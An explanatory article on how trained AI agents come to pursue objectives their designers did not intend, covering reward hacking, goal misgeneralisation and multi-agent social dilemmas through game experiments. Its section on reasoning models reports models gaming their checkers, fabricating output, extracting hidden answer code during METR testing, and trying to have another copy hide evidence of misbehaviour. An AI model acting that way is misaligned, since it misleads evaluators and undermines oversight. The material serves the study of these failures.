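# When an AI's learned objective differs from its designers' goals: lessons from competitive games and traffic control

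## What does it mean for an AI to pursue a different objective from the one its designers intended?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI system as misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers intended. Other definitions also centre on a goal or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. The term covers trivial cases as well as dangerous ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but might do no harm.

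Many of the clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. A few terms from that field make these examples easier to follow.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) describes an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and a reward as a signal about the quality of the agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent uses that signal, which in software is a number, to learn to behave more successfully. Animal trainers have used the same idea for thousands of years, for example by giving a dog a biscuit for sitting so that it sits more often.

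The makers of a garden robot might want it to keep a lawn free of leaves. At each moment, its camera shows it part of the lawn, and it takes one of a few actions: drive forward, turn, run the vacuum, or run the blower. It then receives a reward, such as 1 for every leaf it has just picked up. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

The robot learns its policy by trial and error instead of following one written by hand. At first it acts mostly at random and occasionally runs the vacuum over a leaf, which earns a reward. The training software then adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to the reward more likely in similar situations. After many thousands of attempts, often in a simulated garden, the robot sweeps in an orderly way. Designers usually keep some randomness in the policy during training, because an agent that only repeats what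 has worked so far may never find anything better.

Training aims at the total reward over time, and designers usually make later rewards count for a little less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The robot can therefore do better by driving past three scattered leaves to reach a large heap. An action that earns nothing in itself can also become part of the policy, if it opens the way to reward later.

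The method is widely used outside robots and games. ACM notes that the second phase of ChatGPT's training is a form of reinforcement learning that uses human feedback.

Four more terms help describe how this can go wrong. The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not they have written it down. In this example, it is a lawn without leaves. The *true reward* is the intended objective written as a formula, such as the share of the lawn that is clear at the end of the day. Researchers can use it to judge an agent they trained on something else. A *proxy reward* is a measurable stand-in on which the agent trains, here the count of leaves picked up. The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what the trained agent pursues, and it may differ from the reward it trained on.

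Here, "pursues" describes behaviour and implies no wishes or feelings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stronger notion, "internally-represented goals", which exist within the trained network either as an explicit model of reward or as something implicit that plays a similar role. The behavioural sense is mostly enough for systems that play games or control cars.

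### The reward misstates the intended objective

The garden robot earns one point for each leaf it picks up. It can raise its score by emptying its bag onto the lawn and collecting the same leaves again and again, even though this makes the lawn worse.

*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the reward as written (the proxy reward) and the intended objective (the true reward). *Reward hacking* occurs when an AI exploits that difference by raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Other writers use the terms "goal misspecification", "outer misalignment" or "specification gaming" for much the same problem.

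*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reports a 2022 classification by Pan and colleagues of three ways a proxy can go wrong. The garden example can illustrate each one. In misweighting, the proxy contains the right properties but gives them the wrong importance, as when the makers count both leaves and noise but barely penalize noise. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different property to represent the same concept, such as leaves collected instead of leaves remaining. In scope misspecification, the proxy measures the right property over too small an area, as when a camera covers only the front lawn.

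*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even careful designers cannot entirely avoid a difference between the measure used to train a model and their true goal, which is for the model to satisfy their intent. The training measure is only a proxy for that goal, because people cannot express high-level goals precisely in mathematics. Learning the reward from human judgements does not remove the problem, since the learned reward is also a proxy. Consistent with this argument, an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

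Some difference between the proxy and the true reward is inevitable, but it need not be harmful. A robot trained on a reward that gives noise slightly the wrong weight may learn almost the same policy as one trained with the right weight. Reward hacking also requires a course of action that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, and an agent capable enough to find it.

### The reward is right and the agent learns another goal

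Suppose the makers correct their mistake and reward the robot for the share of the lawn that is clear. They train it in gardens where the leaves always lie under a tree. There, "clear the leaves" and "sweep under the tree" earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the goal the makers intended. Then a customer buys the robot for a garden where the wind piles the leaves against a fence. The robot still sweeps under the tree, where there are no leaves.

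In *goal misgeneralisation*, an AI learns a goal that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stressed that an AI system can pursue an undesired goal even when the designers' specification is correct. In the usual laboratory example, an agent learned to reach a coin in a video game, then went to the coin's old position after researchers had moved it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was sound, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

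Goal misgeneralisation is different from incompetence. A robot that gets stuck in a flower bed in the new garden has failed to carry over its skills, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls capability misgeneralisation. The robot under the tree has kept its skills but applies them to the wrong goal. The two failures need different remedies. An agent might plan ahead with two learned components, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that scores those effects. Better predictions would reduce its blunders, but if the scoring is biased, they would also make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

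To tell a bad reward from a badly learned goal, one can check how much reward the agent would collect in the episode that went wrong. The robot that keeps emptying its bag would collect a lot, so the reward is at fault. The robot that sweeps bare grass would collect very little, which means that the reward was adequate but the robot learned the wrong objective. The answer will not always be this clear, because both faults can occur in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes.

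### Every agent does what its reward asks and the joint result is bad

Now suppose two neighbours each own a robot. Each robot is rewarded according to how clear its owner's lawn is, which is all the owner cares about, and each has learned that goal correctly. Blowing leaves over the fence is faster than bagging them, so both robots learn to do that. The leaves go back and forth, and neither lawn stays clear for long.

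Neither robot would show a fault if inspected by itself. The bad result comes from an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that results from a participant's choice but isn't counted in its own reward. Here, a robot's reward is unaffected by the leaves it blows next door.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) states that even capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may together produce arbitrarily bad outcomes. That claim does not indicate how often this happens. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks compiled from earlier publications, likewise describes networks of agents that may be individually safe but collectively dangerous. It lists miscoordination, in which agents with the same goals fail to cooperate effectively, alongside conflict and collusion. For example, two robots miscoordinate if they block each other at a shared gate when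 either would do well to let the other through.

Whether a case belongs here or under reward misspecification depends partly on whose objective we mean. If a single company runs both robots and wants the whole street tidy, rewarding each robot for only one lawn misspecifies the reward. Cars raise the same ambiguity, because a car's owner and the city may want different things from it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

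The standard game theory model of the neighbours' problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) tell the story behind the name in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. If both stay silent, each serves one year on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and testifying counts as defecting.

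The table below has the same structure but shows rewards instead of prison years, so higher numbers are better. The values come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell is A's reward and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

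If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player can go from 3 to 4 by defecting, so it is not an equilibrium. Although an equilibrium is stable in this narrow sense, it can still be a poor outcome for everyone in it.

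In the table, when A switches from cooperating to defecting, A gains 1 and B loses 3. B's reward falls from 3 to 0 if B cooperates, and from 4 to 1 if B defects. B's loss is an externality because A's reward doesn't include it.

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each participant is tempted to act in a way that leaves all worse off if all do it. Leibo and colleagues give exact conditions. Write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for being exploited, so that here R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0. A game is a social dilemma if

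- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited (3 > 1 and 3 > 0);
- 2R > T + S, so that the players do better by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other (6 > 4);
- T > R or P > S, or both (4 > 3 and 1 > 0).

The last condition covers two motives for defecting, which Leibo and colleagues call greed and fear. Greed (T > R) means that exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, and fear (P > S) means that defecting protects a player from a partner who defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both. In Stag Hunt, another of their examples, mutual cooperation yields 4 and defecting against a cooperator yields only 3, so only fear can drive a player to defect. Both players cooperating is a Nash equilibrium in that game, and so is both defecting. Which one a pair reaches depends on what each player expects the other to do.

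Learning agents can end up in mutual defection without any of this reasoning. If defecting brings a little more reward whatever the other agent does, they will tend to learn to defect through trial and error. The argument covers only a single choice, though, and a large literature studies how cooperation can last when players meet again, for instance through reciprocity or the enforcement of norms. Agents in a game or on a road also have no single action that counts as defecting. They steer, wait and accelerate over hundreds of steps, which is why Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of whole policies.

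### How games and traffic came to be paired

In February 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published experiments with learning agents in two simple video games. In one, two agents gathered apples and could temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. The press covered the work immediately, and some reporters used traffic to explain why it mattered. ScienceAlert gave the example of signals that aim to slow traffic and driverless cars that aim to arrive as quickly as possible, and concluded that each must take account of the other's objectives if society is to get a safe and efficient result. ZME Science gave a similar example, in which an AI controlling traffic lights interferes with another managing air quality.

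ScienceAlert's example of traffic lights and cars is a journalist's analogy, which the apple-gathering experiment did not test. Both agents in the game earned a point per apple. The researchers varied how scarce the apples were and how long a player stayed out after a hit, but not how far the two agents' aims differed, which is central to the analogy.

DeepMind's own remarks about traffic were more cautious. Joel Leibo, the lead author, and his colleagues wrote that such research might help people understand and control complex systems such as traffic. In a comment to Wired that appears in Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, Leibo also suggested that planners could first add a traffic light to a model and see how an agent would adapt to it. In that proposal, the light is part of the agent's surroundings and has no objective of its own. TechCentral's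 *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, said the research had no immediate real-world application.

Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, thought the apple game taught nothing. He reasoned that the agents shot because the rules allowed it and it helped them win; machines, he wrote, "only learn what we tell them to learn". This seems right as an answer to the headlines about aggressive AI, since the shooting can be explained without hostility. But it doesn't fully explain how designers get results they did not want. The robot under the tree learned something nobody had told it to learn, and the two leaf-blowers produced an unwanted result by doing exactly what their owners asked. Experiments with traffic are needed to find out whether lights and cars face payoffs like those in the table, which depends on the rewards engineers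 give them and the roads they share.

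## How can a single game-playing agent score well and still fail its designers?

Video games provide clear examples of both wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals. Researchers can use a game's score as the reward, and they can change a level to see how a trained agent behaves.

### The boat that never finished the race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing (OpenAI, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

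The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

Invented numbers can illustrate why circling earned more points than racing. Suppose each target is worth 1 point, the boat hits three targets in each ten-step lap of the lagoon, and the racecourse offers one target every five steps. The boat then earns 0.3 points per step by circling and 0.2 by racing. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a steady reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 100r, so circling forever is worth 30 points. Racing is worth less than 20 because the targets stop at the finish line.

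An agent that drifted into the lagoon by chance would hit a few targets, and training would make the turns that led there more likely. Longer training would improve its timing, since nothing in the reward favours leaving.

Adding a bonus for finishing might not be enough. If the finish is 500 steps away, the agent values the bonus at 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its full amount. In this example, the bonus would have to be worth more than 1,500 targets to make racing the better choice.

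DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as an example of reward shaping, in which designers give an agent some reward along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, as it did here, unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". For these, designers assign a value Φ(s) to each position s, such as how far along the course it is. The agent then receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When these rewards are discounted and added up over a long run, almost everything cancels except the value of the starting point, which no policy can change, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. The designers still need a separate reward for finishing, which the shaping helps the agent to find.

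OpenAI also suggested training the agent to imitate human players, the vast majority of whom would try to finish the race. It thought even a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. A third option was to train the agent on many similar games so that it could infer a common-sense reward from them. But OpenAI warned that if those games gave only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might wrongly treat doing so as unimportant where the stakes were higher. Developers have since used human feedback widely, though it too is only a proxy for what designers want.

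### Hide-and-seek and the limits of a penalty

Designers often respond to an exploit by penalizing it. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) did this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a study of simulated hide-and-seek with walls, movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, each hider received 1 per step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Although several agents played at once, one team's reward is enough to explain each exploit below.

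A hider that runs away forever can earn as much from this reward as one that builds a shelter. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the work, reported that when leaving the play area carried no penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run endlessly with it. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that ran out of the environment while shielding themselves with boxes. To keep agents in a reasonable space, the researchers gave them a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, ten times what a hider could gain from one step out of sight.

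Agents also found exploits that this penalty did not cover. After 380 million games, seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The simulation let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, and any box it was gripping moved with it. The researchers had expected no new strategies once the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

It isn't clear whether box surfing should count as reward hacking. Baker and colleagues listed it both as one of six stages in the agents' growing skill and as an exploitation of small inaccuracies in the environment. They had no formula for the true reward that could settle the question.

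In another version of the game, hiders protected 50 food pellets. Seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders' reward was the negative of the seekers'. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when seekers could not move, and trapped them there with boxes.

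The researchers tried different penalties for hiders who went too close to the wall, but the hiders still trapped the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box. This strategy took about twice as long to learn. The hiders protected the food, as their reward required, but the researchers also wanted large forts, which the reward did not measure.

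### The coin at the end of the level

In the next experiment, the reward matched the designers' goal. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave agents a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place within reach.

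The agents kept their skill at getting through levels, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A routine that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because coins often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from seeking the coin. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. These percentages are not comparable with the results of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

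The table below shows why training did not separate the two goals. It gives the reward for a level that the agent gets through safely.

| | Coin at the right-hand end (training) | Coin elsewhere (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that seeks the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Policy that goes to the right-hand end | 10 | 0, unless it hits the coin on the way |

Both policies in the table receive the same reward on every training level, so the reward doesn't favor the first. Training on 100,000 levels doesn't help, because the obstacles vary but the coin is always at the end.

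The policy the agent learns then depends on its network and training method, which make some solutions easier to learn than others. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that use simpler features than the intended one, or that offer more frequent signs of progress. Moving right appears to have been easier for their agents to learn than recognising a coin and heading for it.

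When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. But to apply this remedy, designers must predict which features of the training environment might later change.

A little variety in training is not always enough to keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. They then trained others with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner itself.

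Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 if a monster hit it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned nothing. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around, then tested it on 200-step games. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. The agent had enough information to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from that of collecting shields, because in training it had received rewards for apples and none for shields.

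Armstrong and colleagues proposed a different remedy. Their software compared unlabelled images from the new levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for going right. A person could then choose by looking at an example of each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The method is proprietary, and the results come from the company that developed it.

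These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it. In one example that they did not design for this purpose, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

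### Telling the two failures apart

The boat and the CoinRun agent both did something skilful that nobody wanted. As with the garden robot, we can distinguish the two failures by how much reward each agent collected in the process. The boat collected more than a human player, so the reward was at fault. The same would be true of a simulated car that got a high traffic score for blocking a road. The CoinRun agent received no reward when it ran past the coin, so its reward did not cause the failure.

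Another check is to retrain the agent in more varied situations with the same reward. If that corrects the behaviour, as it did in CoinRun, the original training probably left the goal unclear. More training with the same reward would not stop the boat from circling wherever it found targets that reappeared quickly enough.

Researchers also have to rule out plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues did so by separately counting the levels in which the agent died or got stuck. Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they provisionally define as being able to do it well after a little extra training.

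These checks are harder to apply when nobody knows what reward a behaviour would have received. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, and then done the same for a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But during training OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

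### Is a learned objective more than a habit?

Going right is the CoinRun agent's learned objective only in the sense that it describes how the agent behaves. Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour, without requiring the agent to represent them internally. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, so an agent that always ends up at the right-hand wall might be moving right or looking for a wall.

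Langosco and colleagues tested these two possibilities by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, which favours "move right". They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, before passing through, and were not discernibly affected by whether a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin, which is a good reason not to assume that the network contains a single goal.

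One might object that even this reads too much into the behaviour. A person who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job does so out of habit, not because they have the goal of reaching it. Perhaps the CoinRun agent is also acting out of habit.

The usual reply is that a goal predicts what an agent will do in situations it has not met before, while a memorised sequence of moves breaks down there. Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. They asked how probable an agent's path would be if it came from a policy heading for some goal, and how probable if it came from a "device", which in their test was a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. Averaging over the possible goals R and the possible devices d gives

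p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × η(R)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) × η(d)

where η is the probability assigned to each goal or device beforehand. If the first number is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. Goal misgeneralisation then means that an agent's paths are goal-directed on average but earn little reward.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. When a policy went to the place where its target used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For a policy that wandered at random unless it happened on a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves to represent each type of behaviour, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test shows that the definition can distinguish goals from habits, but it doesn't classify the CoinRun agent.

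The objection has some force in CoinRun, where "move right" is about as simple as an objective can be and Armstrong and colleagues' crude routine collected almost as many coins as the trained agent. The agent's behavior in the maze experiment is harder to explain as a habit, because each maze was different and no fixed series of turns would have led to the upper right corner every time. Either way, the designers face much the same practical problem, because the agent uses its skills to get somewhere they did not want it to go.

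### Reasoning models and tests of ability

The agents described so far were trained on one game each. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines similar behaviour in reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could get a high score by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Their work follows 2025 experiments in which reasoning models were asked to beat a chess engine and tampered with the game.

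In one of the eight settings, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. The researchers told it that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

Every leading model the researchers tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Explicitly telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment, or letting it give up on a task, substantially reduced the exploitation but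 did not eliminate it.

The comparison suggests that this kind of training can produce a tendency that carries over to new tasks. The researchers tested the models after training, so a high score earned no reward. The behaviour is harder to classify than the boat's because the test's scoring was faulty, as in the boat race, but the tendency to exploit such faults came from earlier training.

Exploits like these also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, however quickly the model works. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task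 Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, the figure does not show how long the model can run continuously.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

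| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. It also far exceeds the time people need for any of the tasks, which ranges from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But if METR leaves out the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the model's limits.

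METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. METR relied instead on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

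METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less cheating, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

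## Why did apple-gathering agents attack each other while wolf agents hunted together?

The boat and the CoinRun agent each failed while acting alone. When two agents learn in the same place, what earns reward for one depends on what the other has learned. DeepMind's 2017 study examined this with two small games. Agents often learned to attack each other in Gathering and often learned to hunt together in Wolfpack. The learning method was the same in both, so the difference came from what each game rewarded and how hard each behaviour was to learn.

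### The two games

Both games take place on a flat grid. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, use a beam, or stand still. It sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples. Each apple gives its collector a reward of 1 and disappears, then grows back after a fixed time. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set number of steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

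In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is higher if both wolves are within that radius. Leibo and colleagues explain the bonus with a story in which a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can protect it.

When one agent takes an apple, the other cannot have it until it grows back. But when one wolf catches the prey, any other wolf that is close enough gets the same reward.

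The researchers measured cooperation differently in each game. In Gathering, they counted how often an agent fired its beam, including misses, relative to the time when both agents were in play. In Wolfpack, they used the average number of wolves within the capture radius at each capture, which is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 2 if they always hunt together.

### How the agents learned

Each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in a picture of the agent's surroundings and estimates how much discounted reward each of the eight actions will lead to. The agent usually picked the action with the highest estimate. During training it also acted at random, on every step at first and on one step in ten by the end.

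The training software repeatedly draws past steps from a store of the agent's recent experience and uses them to correct the estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimate for taking action a in situation s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next situation. max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in s′, γ is the discount factor, and α controls the size of each correction.

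This rule can teach an agent to fire its beam even though firing earns no reward. Suppose the agent's estimate for firing is 5, and its best estimate once the rival is gone is 7. When the second hit removes the rival, r is 0 and γ max Q is 0.99 × 7, or 6.93. This is more than 5, so the estimate for firing rises, to about 5.19 if α is 0.1. After enough hits like this, firing may have a higher estimate than walking to the next apple.

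The two agents learned independently, each with its own network, and treated each other as part of the environment, like the walls and apples. An agent could learn that it tended to lose apples when a rival stood in a certain place, but it could not reason about what the rival was learning. In the Bloomberg report that TechCentral reprinted, Leibo said the agents also had no short-term memory, so they could not infer each other's intentions.

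When agents learn independently, a change in one agent's policy changes the other's environment, but the usual theory of Q-learning assumes a fixed environment. The researchers accepted this well-known drawback because people and animals also learn among others who are learning.

Each game lasted 1,000 steps. In Gathering, training ran for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 games.

### What made agents attack or cooperate

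Leibo and colleagues changed several features of the games and the agents, and trained new agents under each set of conditions. The table shows the direction of each effect.

| Change | Attacks in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Apples take longer to grow back | More | Does not apply |
| A tagged agent stays out for longer | More | Does not apply |
| Joint captures earn a larger bonus | Does not apply | Less |
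| The capture radius is larger | Does not apply | Less |
| Later rewards count for more (higher γ) | More | More |
| The agent learns from a larger store of experience | Fewer | Less |
| The agent has a larger network | More | Less |

Apple scarcity and removal time matter because they determine whether an attacker gains more apples than it misses while attacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two agents sharing the apples each collect one every ten steps, while an agent alone collects two. An attack takes ten steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, so it misses one apple. Removing the rival for 25 steps gains the attacker 2.5 extra apples, which makes the attack worthwhile, but removing it for only five steps gains half an apple, which does not. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival.

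The discount factor matters because an attacker loses reward first and gains it later. With γ at 0.99, the attacker in this example loses 0.96 and gains 2.01 from the 25-step removal. With γ at 0.9, it loses 0.65 and gains only 0.32, so an agent that gives less weight to the future does better by leaving its rival alone. The researchers give the same reason for the effect in Gathering. They do not explain why agents with a higher γ also hunted alone more often in Wolfpack, where one might expect them to wait more willingly for a partner.

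The researchers compared the default store of 100,000 steps of experience with a store of a million. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how the other behaves. They suggest that in Gathering, this helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chances to learn to catch the prey together.

The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey together. At other times one wolf found the prey and waited for the other to arrive before catching it. But when the bonus and the capture radius were small, they more often captured the prey alone.

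The effect of the capture radius is harder to interpret than the others. The measure counts wolves inside the radius, so a larger radius could raise the count even if the wolves moved exactly as before. Some of the apparent increase in cooperation may come from this.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues found the increase in attacks at every level of apple scarcity they compared.

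The researchers attribute both results to how difficult the behaviour is to learn. An agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other agent. To attack, it has to line up with a moving target and hit it twice. A larger network can learn that skill more easily, and the agent uses the skill because it increases its reward.

In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler because the wolf only has to follow the prey. To collect the bonus, it must also keep track of where its partner is. Cooperation is the harder skill here, so the larger network helps the wolves cooperate.

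On this account, a larger network makes complicated behaviour easier to learn, but doesn't make agents more aggressive or cooperative in general. The game determines whether the behaviour helps or harms the other agent. The explanation fits both games, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. A more direct test would be to change only the difficulty of aiming, for instance by widening the beam, and see whether the gap between large and small networks closed.

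The researchers also limit their claims about people. They say one may interpret network size as cognitive capacity. But because the learning method is a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, they say their model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit and leaves out conscious deliberation.

### From play to a payoff table

To compare Gathering with the prisoner's dilemma, Leibo and colleagues treated the choice of a whole policy as one move.

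They first took a set of peaceful policies, C, from agents trained where apples were plentiful and removals short. They took a set of aggressive policies, D, from agents trained where apples were scarce and removals long. They then matched policies from the two sets against each other for one game at a time and repeated this until the average rewards settled. If V(X, Y) is the average reward of an agent using a policy from X against one using a policy from Y, the four entries in the table are

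R = V(C, C), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C), P = V(D, D).

The researchers call a game a *sequential social dilemma* if these four numbers meet the conditions for an ordinary social dilemma. "Sequential" means that cooperating and defecting take many steps. A policy with an intermediate level of aggression belongs to neither the peaceful set nor the aggressive set.

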